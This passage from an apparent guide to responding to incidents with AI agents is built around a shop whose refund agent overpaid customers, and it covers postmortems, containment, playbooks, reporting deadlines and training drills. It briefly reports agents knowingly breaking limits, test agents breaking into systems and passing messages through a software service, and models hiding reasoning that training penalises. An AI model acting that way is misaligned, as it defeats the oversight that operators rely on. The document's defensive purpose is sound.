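Google's *Postmortem Culture* recommends deciding beforehand which events require a postmortem. Its examples include any data loss, intervention by the on-call engineer, and a monitoring failure. The shop's refunds meet two of these criteria, since the engineer had to step in and a finance clerk, rather than the monitoring, caught the problem.

A blameless postmortem identifies causes without condemning any person or team. It assumes that everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. This approach is practical because people who expect punishment hide the facts that others need to prevent a repeat. Google traces the idea to health care and aviation, where mistakes can be fatal.

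The *Postmortem Culture* chapter in Google's later workbook describes an automated process that erased servers' disks before the company retired them. The process failed partway through one group of servers, so engineers ran it again. The list of machines to erase was now empty, because the first run had already dealt with them. A bug made the software treat the empty list as "no filter", and within minutes it erased the disks of every server of that type worldwide. Few users noticed, since other data centers took over, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

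Google spent several weeks adding checks so that running the process twice would be harmless, rather than blaming the person who pressed the button a second time. A similar failure three years later was slower and affected far fewer machines, which Google attributes to those changes. Google also wants each follow-up task to have an owner, a priority and an end state that someone can verify. For example, someone can verify "The payments tool rejects refunds over $100 that lack an approval" but not "Be more careful."

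Google credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages. That is plausible, but a company that adopts many good habits at once can't easily tell which of them helped.

### One root cause or several

Google's handbooks often talk about finding the root cause, but they also cite the safety researchers Richard Cook and Sidney Dekker on the idea's limits. Cook argued that complex systems always contain many small faults and fail only when several combine, so singling one out is a mistake. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, raises a related objection. She treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits, and looks beyond the last broken part to the managers and rules that were supposed to control the system.

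The Etsy outage fits Cook's description. It required a closed shop, a blog post that linked to the shop, and software that failed to store the resulting error and so repeated a slow request on every page load. Removing any of the three would have ended the outage, so no single one was the root cause.

Mace wants responders to act before they fully understand an outage, but says they must first identify the kind of failure. For instance, moving traffic away from a broken server is useless if a bad release will reach the next server half an hour later.

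Etsy's engineers took down the blog post because that was quick. They left the sidebar's blog section off overnight while they changed the software to store the error, because another closed shop could have caused the same trouble. A responder should likewise pick the cause she can remove fastest and most safely, but she should not write it up afterward as the only cause. For example, if she corrects a mistyped refund limit and closes the case, the payments tool will still pay whatever the agent requests.

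### Blamelessness when an agent chose the action

Assuming good intentions works for people because it encourages them to talk. Assuming them in a model would prejudge a question the investigation is supposed to settle. The employee who wrote the agent's instructions and the engineer who gave it a refund tool should get the usual protection from blame. The postmortem should record the model's tendency to break a limit as a finding about a component, like the bug that caused an empty list to be misread.

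A postmortem finding about an agent's behavior should include the model version, the situation and the rate. "In 7 of 20 replays, this version paid more than the limit in its instructions" is more useful than "The agent was greedy" because the next responder can test it. If the replays can't show whether the agent knowingly broke its instructions or was confused, the postmortem should include that uncertainty.

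Blaming the model, like blaming a person, can end a review too early. The reviewers would still need to ask why the agent could move money unchecked and why six minutes passed before anyone noticed. But a review can also be too lenient toward the model, as Anthropic's first account of the break-ins by Claude was.

An employee who fears blame may hide a mistake, and a model may likewise learn to hide reasoning that training penalizes. Developers who use incident traces for training should therefore be careful about penalizing the text that revealed the cause.

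Google's writers say that you can't "fix" people but can fix the systems around them. A developer can retrain a model, but the shop can't, and a retrained model may behave differently in other ways. The shop should therefore start its repairs with the check in the payments tool, whatever it concludes about the model. A blameless review should still include the decisions people made. For example, a review of what Mythos 5 did should include Anthropic's choice to release the more usable version, even if everyone who made that choice meant well.

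### Habits that carry over, and habits that fail

Asking what changed works well for agents if the list of changes includes prompts, tools, permissions, model versions, memory and the documents the agent reads. Listening to users also helps. Google's Detectr system groups complaints from social media, support requests and forums, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues say it was the primary route of escalation for many outages. Such complaints are even more valuable for agents, because dashboards may show no problem while an agent misbehaves.

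Mace's generic mitigations also have versions for agents. The last two columns below apply them to the shop.

| Mitigation | Version for the shop's agent | Harm or risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Restore the earlier prompt, tool or model | Refunds already paid; false notes in memory |
| Data rollback | Restore the memory from before the fault | The agent forgets real payments along with false notes |
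| Degraded service | Answer questions but pay no refunds | Customers wait for money they are owed |
| Block list | Refuse messages from one customer or source | The same planted text arrives from elsewhere |
| Quarantine | Hand the affected conversations to a person | A fault that all conversations share |

After rolling back an agent, an engineer needs to repeat the failed request many times to check that the fault is gone, whereas with other software one successful repeat would normally be enough. If the fault appears in one run out of ten, she needs 29 clean runs before the chance that an unfixed agent would pass them all drops below 5%. If it appears in one run out of a hundred, she needs 299.

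The same arithmetic weakens gradual release, in which a team first gives a new version to a small share of users. If the shop sends the new version 200 conversations in a day, a fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations has an 82% chance of not appearing. Gradual release still limits the damage from common faults, but a first day without faults is weak evidence that there are no rare ones.

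Intermittent faults also slow the search for the change that caused them. With a binary search, an engineer can normally find the faulty one of 64 recent changes in six rounds. If the fault appears in only one run out of ten, each round could take 29 runs, for a total of 174. She could still have up to a one in four chance of going wrong, because a faulty version might pass all 29 runs by luck.

The most serious difference is that rolling back the agent does not recover the $5,760 or recall any emails it sent. Each external action needs its own remedy, such as a request to the bank or a correction to the customer, and some actions cannot be remedied.

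Rollback can even cause new harm. If the engineer restores the agent's memory from before the incident, returns that were already refunded may look unpaid, and the agent may refund them again. Google's disk erasure went wrong similarly when a process reran on work it had already done. Before restarting the agent, the engineer should compare its open cases with the bank's list of payments. The payments tool should also block a second refund for the same item, regardless of what the agent's memory contains.

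When an action is hard to undo, the best protection comes before it runs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require that every system used by Google's operations agents support a dry run, which predicts the result of an action without carrying it out. Google's engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every action under way and blocks new ones. A dry run of the shop's first bad refund would have shown a payment of $480 against a limit of $100, if the checking software had the right limit.

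## Playbooks, roles and reporting

Responders have no time during an incident to choose among the methods described so far, so organizations need to write them into a playbook beforehand. The main published guides are a useful start, but they give far more help with stopping an agent than with finding out why it misbehaved.

### What the published guides cover

NIST's SP 800-61 is for security staff in organizations of any size. Earlier versions explained how to carry out each step, but Nelson and colleagues dropped those instructions from the 2025 revision because the details change too often and vary too much between organizations. When the previous version came out in 2012, responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new version organizes the work under six continuing functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.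 Nelson and colleagues value root-cause analysis for its lessons, but all their example incidents involve an attacker.

The ten federal practices of October 2026 are mainly for organizations that train or test agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that they especially concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The last column below is an interpretation of what each practice would mean for the shop.

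| Stage | Practice | Version for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and build technical controls | Enforce the $100 limit in the payments tool |
| Prepare | 2. Get the organization and its staff ready | Decide who may stop the agent |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Send an alert for any unapproved refund over $100 |
| Detect | 4. Test and secure the monitors | Check that the alert works and the agent can't disable it |
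| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyze evidence | Save the traces, settings and memory |
| Respond | 6. Reduce and shut down unwanted activity | Switch off refunds |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Try to break the limit before turning refunds back on |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Call the bank and the customers |
| Report | 9. Notify the government | Find out which agencies need to know |
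| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish an account that other shops can learn from |

Some of the advice from NIST, NSA and CISA addresses faults in the summer's break-ins. The agencies recommend telling agents exactly what is in scope, which Anthropic's exercises had not done. They also recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels, whereas OpenAI's agents had turned a software service into a message board. They advise operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The practices include analyzing evidence, but they make resuming conditional on verified containment rather than a confirmed diagnosis.

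The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has more specific steps. It is written for readers ranging from executives to responders. Its phases are preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and a review afterward. For an agent, CoSAI recommends making copies for investigators before disabling tools and tightening permissions. This order makes sense if copying takes seconds, but if it takes ten minutes, the shop would lose another $9,600 in refunds.

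CoSAI's six sample playbooks all concern attacks, such as prompt injection and poisoned training data. CoSAI also lists "Rogue Agentic AI" as a type of incident, such as an agent that closes a curtain when a user says "thanks", but has no sample playbook for it. This is a serious gap, since 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 did not involve an attacker, according to Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026). Those incidents predate today's agents, but Wang and colleagues found a similar share, 86%, among harmful agent incidents.

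*AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, pays the most attention to causes. It is for executives, security teams and policymakers, and for small companies where one person may handle both security and AI. The institute judges a system by how well people can observe and control it. A company that can stop its agent but can't see what went wrong is likely to shut down too much. The institute wants records that let responders trace a fault to an outside service, contaminated data or the model, and isolate only the faulty part.

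The goal is good, but the AI Safety Institute says the document is not a list of best practices, and a responder at 2:16 would find few instructions in it. The institute also proposes an "AI as an Incident Judge" that infers the cause and chooses what to contain. In one of its hypothetical cases, the AI finishes the whole response before a person steps in. Current AI investigators make too many mistakes for that, although they could safely take small, reversible actions such as freezing refunds.

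### Gaps that practitioners named

NIST's Internal Report 8621 covers its May workshop on AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended. In its summary, NIST lists areas for further work, including incident readiness at model developers, evidence collection and information sharing. It also wants to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility.

Robert Saul runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers during security incidents. In his workshop talk *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) says that customers often improvise containment and do more damage than the attacker. For example, killing an agent can corrupt data that other systems depend on. Customers also lose track of the accounts and keys that their AI systems use, so they can't tell what an attacker could access with a stolen key. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree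 for each component that lists the ways to contain it, how each would affect the business, and who has authority to accept that effect.

Brennen, of the technology investor In-Q-Tel, says that finding the cause can take weeks. Before deployment, every AI system should therefore have a short-term containment plan to cover those weeks. The shop's plan could be to let the agent answer questions while staff handle refunds by hand.

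Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) say in *When the Playbook Breaks* that most companies now have an inventory of their AI systems and an acceptable-use policy, but far fewer know what they would do if someone compromised one of those systems. Meghnagi and colleagues are consultants at Deloitte, which sells help with such problems, but Saul describes much the same weakness.

### Incident command

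US emergency services use the Incident Command System to coordinate people from different agencies. *Reliability, Security, and AI Risk* describes IMAG, a system modeled on it for managing technology incidents. The first four roles below are common in technology companies, and an agent incident needs the other three as well.

| Role | Job | In the refund incident |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Sets priorities and assigns work | Keeps refunds off while others investigate |
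| Operations | Makes every change to the live system | Switches off the refund tool |
| Communications | Keeps staff, customers and partners informed | Warns support staff that refunds will be late |
| Scribe | Records times, decisions, evidence and theories | Notes when refunds went off and who decided |
| Model specialist | Knows how the model behaves and how to test it | Designs the replays and questions the provider |
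| Scaffold specialist | Knows the prompts, tools, memory and permissions | Compares requests with payments and looks for queued jobs |
| Stop authority | Accepts the business cost of stopping | Approves a full shutdown if switching off refunds isn't enough |

At 2:16 the shop's engineer holds all seven roles. When a colleague arrives, one should take command and the other should investigate, because it is hard to read traces closely while keeping track of everything else. Only one person should change the live system at a time. If the scaffold specialist edited the instructions while someone else rolled back the model, nobody would know which change had worked.

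The scribe's log matters most when different people have different pieces of evidence. During OpenAI's July 5 response, the leaders might have learned about the message board from a shared log, since other staff had already seen it.

In CoSAI's example, the commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and the legal team advises. According to CyberScoop, the federal agencies want executives, once informed of the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Both arrangements suit a long shutdown, but an emergency stop shouldn't wait for a lawyer or an executive. The engineer should be able to stop the agent without approval, as long as the resulting losses stay within a limit the organization has agreed in advance. Restarting it can require someone more senior, since a delay at that point usually does less harm than a mistake.

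### What each company holds, and what it should ask for

The Japanese institute imagines a warehouse agent that reads a report containing hidden instructions and ships goods at night. When the warehouse owner investigates, the model's developer says the model is normal, and the company that supplied the agent blames an unexpected command. Both answers could be true, but the owner never learns the cause without better records.

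CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model and its servers, and consumers responsible for prompts, filters and monitoring. The two can still disagree about who is at fault when a model ignores a clear instruction. The provider can say that the consumer should have enforced the instruction in software, and the consumer can say that the model should have obeyed it. They don't need to settle this during the incident, but each needs evidence from the other.

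| Party | Evidence it holds | What it can stop | What it should request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model updates, serving faults, sometimes the full chain of thought | Access to the model, for one customer or all | From the deployer: reply identifiers, instructions and tool results. From the injured party: times and records of the harm |
| Deployer | Traces, settings, approvals, tool logs | The agent, its tools and its credentials | From the developer: recent changes, similar reports and a hold on deleting records. From the injured party: a list of what the agent did |
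| Injured third party | Its own logs, messages, payments and damaged files | The agent's access to its systems | From both: a stop, the accounts and addresses used, any data taken, and proof that the activity has ended |

A company harmed by another organization's agent may not know whom to contact. SANS, a security training organization, suggests checking beforehand whether the company's response plan covers a vendor's test that breaks into its systems. The plan should include whom to call, what to request and the company's obligations to its customers. Operators can help by publishing a contact address, and the federal practices recommend a channel for affected outsiders to report problems.

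The deployer should keep evidence requests narrow enough for the developer to answer quickly. The developer may answer "Did the model or its servers change between noon and 2:10?" within the hour, but will probably refer "Send us everything about the model" to its lawyers. The deployer should ask the developer to preserve its records before asking to see them, because automatic deletion could destroy evidence while the two companies negotiate.

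The diagnosis may also affect who pays. The Japanese institute discusses a United Nations model law on automated contracts. Under one article, the other party can't rely on an automated action if they knew or should have known that the system's user did not reasonably expect it. A customer who received $480 for a $48 lamp probably should have known that the shop did not expect to pay that much. Countries can choose whether to adopt the model law, so the shop would need advice on its own country's rules.

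### The first hour

The sequence below combines the methods from earlier sections. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and a team should adjust the times to its own systems. Minute 0 is when someone first reports the problem.

| Minutes | Do this | Branches |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Name a commander and start the log. Ask whether anyone is in physical danger. | If the agent is causing the danger, stop it. If stopping it would cause danger, switch to the backup first. |
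| 2–5 | Check whether the harm is continuing and what will soon become irreversible. | If it is continuing, switch off the tool responsible. If nobody knows which tool that is, revoke all the agent's credentials. |
| 5–10 | Confirm that the harm has stopped, using records the agent can't change. Save the traces, memory, settings and model version. | If it hasn't stopped, pause the agent with its state saved, then look for queued jobs, sub-agents and stolen credentials. If outsiders are affected, call them now. |
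| 10–20 | Find out when the trouble began, how many agents have it and what changed. Compare one request with its result. Question the provider. | If the request was right and the result wrong, repair the tool. If no trace contains the action, treat the credentials as stolen. If the request was wrong, continue. |
| 20–30 | List the possible causes with rough probabilities. One person checks the likeliest and another checks the most dangerous. | If there are signs of an attacker, look for other ways in and isolate whatever the agent read. |
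| 30–50 | Run 20 exact replays in isolation, and 20 with one suspected cause removed. | If only the exact replays show the fault, the suspected cause is probably right. If both sets do, test another. If neither does, keep the restrictions. |
| 50–60 | Choose whether to restart, wait or hand over. Check the reporting deadlines. | If the cause is uncertain, apply the restart conditions below. |

A team whose replays are too slow to fit should do fewer of them, not delay containment.

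The hour may end without an answer. Suppose the shop's engineer finds no change in that day's settings and her colleague finds no planted text in the other eleven conversations. Using the invented probabilities from the worked example, a changed model is now the most likely cause, at about 38%. A wrong configuration is at 33%, a knowing breach at 25% and planted instructions at 5%. Her handover note at 3:16 might read:

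- Refunds have been off since 2:16. The agent is still answering questions.
- Twelve refunds of $480 went out, and the bank's list shows none since.
- The agent asked for $480 each time, so the payments tool is not the cause.
- The cause is unknown. A changed model, an old configuration error and a knowing breach are all plausible.
- The provider has our reply identifiers and promised an answer by 4:00. A model or server change today would make the first theory much more likely.
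- Don't restore the agent's old memory until someone has compared its open cases with the bank's payments.
- Only the head of payments may turn refunds back on.

In the note, the engineer separates what she knows from what she suspects and states what would change her mind. If she had written only "Probably a model update, provider looking into it," the next person might stop considering the other causes.

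### Restarting before the cause is certain

The shop can't always wait for a diagnosis, and it may never get one. It can restart safely if its protections work under every cause that is still plausible. CoSAI recommends restoring service in stages with extra monitoring, and getting leaders' approval at important points. For an agent with an uncertain cause, the conditions should be more specific:

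1. Software outside the agent limits the harm, and someone has tried to break the limit and failed.
2. The limit covers everything the agent can do, not just what went wrong. If the model may be breaking rules knowingly, it could try another tool.
3. No leftover jobs, false notes or exposed credentials remain.
4. The agent restarts with a small share of the work, and a rule set in advance stops it again.
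5. A named person who understands the remaining uncertainty accepts the risk in writing.

Better containment can be worth more than a better diagnosis. Suppose the fault has a 40% chance of returning and would cost $100,000 over the weekend before anyone noticed. The expected loss is $40,000. If another four hours of diagnosis halved the chance, the expected loss would fall to $20,000. A cap of $2,000 a day on total refunds would limit the weekend's loss to $4,000 and the expected loss to $1,600, even if the team learned nothing more about the cause.

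If nobody can build such a limit, the shop should keep that part of the agent switched off. A cap on refunds won't stop an agent from sending customers' details to a stranger. Fixing only the route an agent used last time isn't enough either, as OpenAI found when it restarted its tests in July.

### Reporting deadlines

Reporting duties depend on the company's location, its industry and the kind of harm. The table gives deadlines from the laws and code as originally adopted. Later amendments may have changed these deadlines. CoSAI advises getting legal help to work out which ones apply.

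| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days after learning of a serious incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that have signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
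| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organizations that control personal data | 72 hours after learning of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Essential and important organizations, such as energy companies | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
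| US cyber incident law (CIRCIA) | Critical infrastructure companies | 72 hours for a major incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment, once the final rule takes effect |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider should check whether they apply to its system yet. The CIRCIA rule was still pending in September 2026, and Poireault (2026) reported in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that important details remained uncertain. Under the ten federal practices, notifying the US government of a control incident is voluntary.

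The shop's refunds would probably trigger none of these deadlines, because the shop lost only money and doesn't develop models. That would change if the agent had also revealed the personal details of customers in the EU. If the shop learned of the leak at 2:16 on Friday, its 72 hours would run out at 2:16 on Monday.

Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, proposes a mandatory AI incident repository under federal oversight, where engineers could report anonymously. Aviation has first-hand reports and confidential channels. A similar system for AI would help responders estimate how common each cause of misbehavior is, if the reports included the evidence for the diagnosis.

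### Reporting a provisional diagnosis

A company usually has to report an incident before it knows the cause, because the deadlines run from when it learns of the incident. The EU AI Act requires a report once a provider finds a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act allows an incomplete first report, GDPR lets companies provide information in stages, and SB 53 lets developers amend their reports.

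A first report should state what happened and when, the harm so far, what the company has stopped, and what might still be happening. It should then list the plausible causes and the next check for each. The shop could write: "The agent paid twelve refunds above its limit. We do not know why. We have found no sign of an attack, but have not ruled one out." If the cause determines whether a rule applies, the company should call the event a possible control incident or a possible data breach, and meet the shortest deadline that could apply.

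A report should avoid claims about what the agent wanted until someone has tested them. Later evidence undermined the first accounts that both OpenAI and Anthropic gave of their models' behavior. Publishing a sentence like "The model had learned nothing to suggest the systems were real" would be dangerous if the only evidence for it were the model's own account.

Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the AI system during its investigation in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. The safest course is to contain the harm, save an untouched copy of the system and experiment only on other copies.

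When the diagnosis changes, the company should send a correction to everyone who received the first version, including the injured party. It should explain which evidence prompted the change and whether anyone needs to act differently. For example, a customer who has blocked one suspicious message needs to know if the actual problem was a stolen password.

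## Training the responders

A playbook is of little use to someone who can't carry out its steps. An engineer who has read a hundred traces can compare a refund request with the resulting payment in a minute, while one who has never opened a trace may need half an hour.

A responder has to read traces quickly and know how models and scaffolds usually fail. She has to keep several explanations in mind, choose tests that are safe and informative, and act before she is certain. Few people have practiced all of these skills, because they come from different jobs. The table below is based on a judgment about what each job involves, not on a survey.

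| Group | Usual strengths | Common gaps | Likely mistake with the shop's refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | Saving evidence, tracing credentials, deciding quickly | How models fail when nobody is attacking | Block the customer who pasted in odd text and leave the wrong limit in place |
| Reliability engineers | Restoring service, finding what changed | Doubting a transaction that succeeded, testing motives | Roll back and trust one clean rerun |
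| Alignment researchers | Reading a model's reasoning, designing replays | Live systems, being on call, acting on partial evidence | Start 80 replays while refunds are still going out |

OpenAI's July 5 response, which would have suited a human intruder, had the gap in the top row.

### What trials in medicine found

Some of the best evidence that practice changes real decisions comes from a trial of a video game about injured patients. In *Using Serious Games to Increase the Implementation of Trauma Triage Guidelines*, Mohan, Chang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 800 emergency physicians to play the game or continue their usual education. All the physicians worked at hospitals that should transfer severely injured patients to a trauma center. Those assigned to the game played for two hours at first, then for 20 minutes each quarter.

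Over the next year, the players failed to transfer 49% of their severely injured older patients, compared with 57% for the other group. The adjusted difference was 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 13). The groups did not differ significantly in unnecessary transfers or in deaths and readmissions. About three hours of practice therefore changed doctors' transfer decisions for real patients, but the trial did not show that patients fared better.

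The game mainly made doctors more willing to transfer patients when in doubt, although its designers had expected it to make them better at recognizing severe injuries. In *An Educational Video Game in Trauma Triage at Nontrauma Centers*, Mohan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the same physicians on simulated patients and measured the two effects separately. Willingness to transfer rose by 0.6 standard deviations, while the ability to tell severe from minor injuries improved by 0.2. In the simulation, players missed fewer necessary transfers than the other physicians (22% against 38%) but made more unnecessary ones (39% against 34%).

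Drills could likewise make responders quicker to stop an agent without making them better at telling when something is wrong. This would help a team at the shop that waits too long, because the stop threshold there is only 2%, but it would hurt a team whose agent schedules ambulances. A drill program should therefore include some false alarms and count needless stops.

Coaching produced a larger effect in a much smaller trial. Mohan, Elmer and colleagues (2023), in *Testing a Novel Deliberate Practice Intervention to Improve Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave physicians three 30-minute video sessions with a coach. The physician sorted ten injured patients in 90 seconds while thinking aloud, then compared two cases to find the rule that separated them. In a later simulation, coached physicians followed the guidelines in 50 of 99 decisions, compared with 13 of 84 for physicians with no extra training.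 Only 47 of the 72 physicians in the trial took the simulation, so part of the gap may be due to differences in who stayed in each group. But the format is easy to copy, and a coach could show an engineer two traces with the same wrong refund, one caused by a bad setting and one by planted text, and ask what distinguishes them.

Students also seem to improve when they work through many different cases with feedback. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* followed 1,066 students through 12,400 computer cases. With practice, their scores rose by 72% for justifying a diagnosis and by 40% for ordering tests. The study had no control group, so ordinary coursework may explain some of the gain. *Effects of reflection and immediate feedback to improve clinical reasoning* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial of 87 dermatology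 students, in which those who practiced with reflection and immediate feedback diagnosed more accurately.

*How and When Should Clinical Reasoning Be Taught in Undergraduate Medicine* (Wark, Drovandi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 teaching studies and found improvements in 46. That count probably overstates the benefit of training, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Pooling six randomized trials gave an average gain of 2.23 points (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 3.80), but results varied between trials far more than chance would explain. The gain was statistically significant for students who had begun clinical work but not for beginners. New engineers may likewise need to learn how the agent works before drills help them much.

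### Checklists, reflection and lessons about bias

A list of possible causes helps if it includes the right one. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) had 90 medical students diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students received a list of 17 diagnoses, which included the correct one for only half of the cases.

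| Help given | Correct diagnoses | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 2 min 59 s |
| Instruction to write down and rank possible diagnoses | 53% | 3 min 28 s |
| List that included the right diagnosis | 75% | 3 min 52 s |
| List that left it out | 43% | 4 min 20 s |

Only the complete list made a significant difference. Students with an incomplete list did no better than those with none, even though they knew that the answer might be missing. The shop's list of eight causes therefore needs a ninth line for "something else", and someone should add to the list after every surprise. Other checklist studies also had mixed results. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* found four such studies, including one in which diagnosis with a symptom checklist was no more accurate than usual care.

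Results conflict on whether structured reflection improves diagnostic accuracy. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, compared first impressions with a short and a long reflection exercise in 186 students, and neither exercise helped. But *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* cites a benefit among residents (qualified doctors in training), with odds ratios of 2.31 in the first year and 2.03 in the second. An odds ratio of 2 would raise accuracy from 50% to 67%. Residents may benefit because they know enough to find something useful on a second look.

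Teaching people about bias has the least evidence behind it. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* found 13 papers. Five concerned cognitive bias, and only one of the 13 was a randomized trial. In one of the five, students who took a tutorial on bias with a checklist scored higher than other students, but the study had only 40 students and didn't assign them randomly. An organization with one training day a year should therefore use it to work through cases.

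### The Wheel of Misfortune and tabletop exercises

Google's reliability engineers have long practiced on simulated outages. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes a weekly exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune. A game master prepares a scenario, often from a real past outage, and picks two people to be on call. The game master announces an alert, the two say what they would check or change, and the game master tells them what they would see. The game master also plays any other team they call. The exercise lasts 30 to 60 minutes, and the rest of the team watches.

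Google lets the game master steer players away from false leads to keep the game moving. In a diagnostic drill, the game master should hold back, because players need to practice recovering from false leads.

Some Google teams also break real systems that carry no live traffic. The Search team calls its version "Let's burn a search cluster to the ground!" Before each break, everyone predicts how the system will react and explains why. The quarterly exercise also exposes new bugs, because the system often fails less gracefully than the engineers expected. New engineers later take real alerts while an experienced colleague separately diagnoses the same problem but changes nothing. The shop could have a new responder and an experienced one diagnose the same old traces separately, then compare their diagnoses.

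Security teams more often use tabletop exercises, in which people from different departments talk through an incident. CISA held a four-hour exercise about an AI incident with more than 50 experts, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Hosts AI-based Tabletop Exercise*. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The aims were to improve information sharing and find weak procedures. These discussions can reveal problems such as not knowing whom to call, but they don't test whether responders can read a trace.

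Neither Google nor CISA reports a measured effect on later incidents. Google recommends its exercise based on experience, and the medical trials make a benefit plausible.

*The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a tabletop exercise from the consultancy Synergetic Solutions, comes closer to a diagnostic drill. A support agent has changed bookings for 19 customers, and an engineer learns that the model's provider released an update the evening before. The engineer starts drafting a rollback and a note blaming the vendor. Fifteen minutes later, an access log shows that the agent's credential had also been used to export guest records, from an unfamiliar address, before the agent's suspicious run began. The exercise's rule is that the narrator never lies but characters can be wrong. I think this is a good rule because players who expect tricks learn to distrust the game master instead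 of weighing evidence.

Few organizations seem to practice for AI incidents. *Preparing for AI incidents* (Hengesbaugh, 2026) reports that many have rehearsed their plans for cyberattacks but few have updated them for AI. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), OpenAI says its teams work through a range of scenarios, but the industry planning that the article describes is mainly about educating Congress.

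### A complete drill: the desk fans

The drill below is invented and untested. It takes 40 minutes, plus 20 for discussion, and needs a game master and three to six players.

The shop has a purchasing agent that reorders stock and may place orders of up to $2,000 without approval. The drill starts at 9:40 on a Tuesday. The players can ask for any record, and the game master reveals some facts only if they ask.

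| Earliest minute | Fact | How the players learn it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A supplier phones to ask why the shop has ordered the same desk fan three times this morning. | Announcement |
| 1 | The agent has placed 20 orders since 9:00, worth $38,000, and places another every two minutes. Two would be normal. | On request, or at minute 5 |
| 3 | The largest supplier ships at 10:00. The shop can't cancel after that. | On request, or at minute 10 |
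| 8 | Before one order, the agent wrote: "Keep this under $2,000 so it doesn't need approval." | Announcement |
| 10 | The same sentence appears in most of last month's normal orders. The shop's purchasing guide tells the agent to keep routine orders under the limit. | On request |
| 10 | The stock tool has reported zero for every product since 8:55. The warehouse has 140 of the fans. | On request |
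| 15 | In ten exact replays, the agent always orders fans. With the right stock figure, it never does. | On request |
| 20 | The agent that runs the website uses the same tool and has marked 300 products as sold out. | On request, or at minute 30 |

The true cause is the stock tool, which reports a timeout as zero stock. The warehouse system began timing out at 8:55, and the agent then responded sensibly to what looked like a shop with no stock.

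The sentence about approval is the misleading clue, because it sounds like an agent evading a control. The sentence is genuine, but it would appear whether or not the agent was misbehaving, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Players can discover this only by looking at normal orders. If they blame the model and replace it, the new model will also see zero fans and order more.

The game master should score the players on three measures and keep the scores separate, so that stopping the agent quickly can't hide a wrong diagnosis.

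- **Time to containment.** Record when the players switch off ordering and when they stop the website agent's changes. Each minute of delay on ordering adds $950 of unwanted stock. Note any healthy service they shut down as well, such as the support agent.
- **Accuracy.** Give two points for naming the stock tool and citing its records, one for naming it as a guess, and none for another cause.
- **Calibration.** At minutes 10, 20 and 40, each player privately writes down a probability for every cause still in play, including "something else". Writing separately keeps the most senior person from setting everyone's numbers.

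### Scoring calibration

A responder is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time. She decides whether to stop the agent by comparing her probabilities with a threshold, so a wrong probability can lead to a wrong decision even if the theory she thinks most likely is usually right.

The Brier score measures the error in a set of probabilities. For each cause, take the probability the player gave it and subtract 1 if the cause was true or 0 if it was false. Square the results and add them up. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Suppose two players wrote these numbers at minute 10, just after they heard the misleading clue:

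| Cause | Player A | Squared error | Player B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing breach | 70% | 0.4900 | 35% | 0.1225 |
| Faulty tool (true) | 10% | 0.8100 | 30% | 0.4900 |
| Wrong instructions | 10% | 0.0100 | 20% | 0.0400 |
| Hostile input | 5% | 0.0025 | 10% | 0.0100 |
| Something else | 5% | 0.0025 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| **Brier score** | | **1.315** | | **0.665** |

Both players favored the wrong cause, but B kept the right one open. A did worse than someone with no information, who would give each of the five causes 20% and score 0.80.

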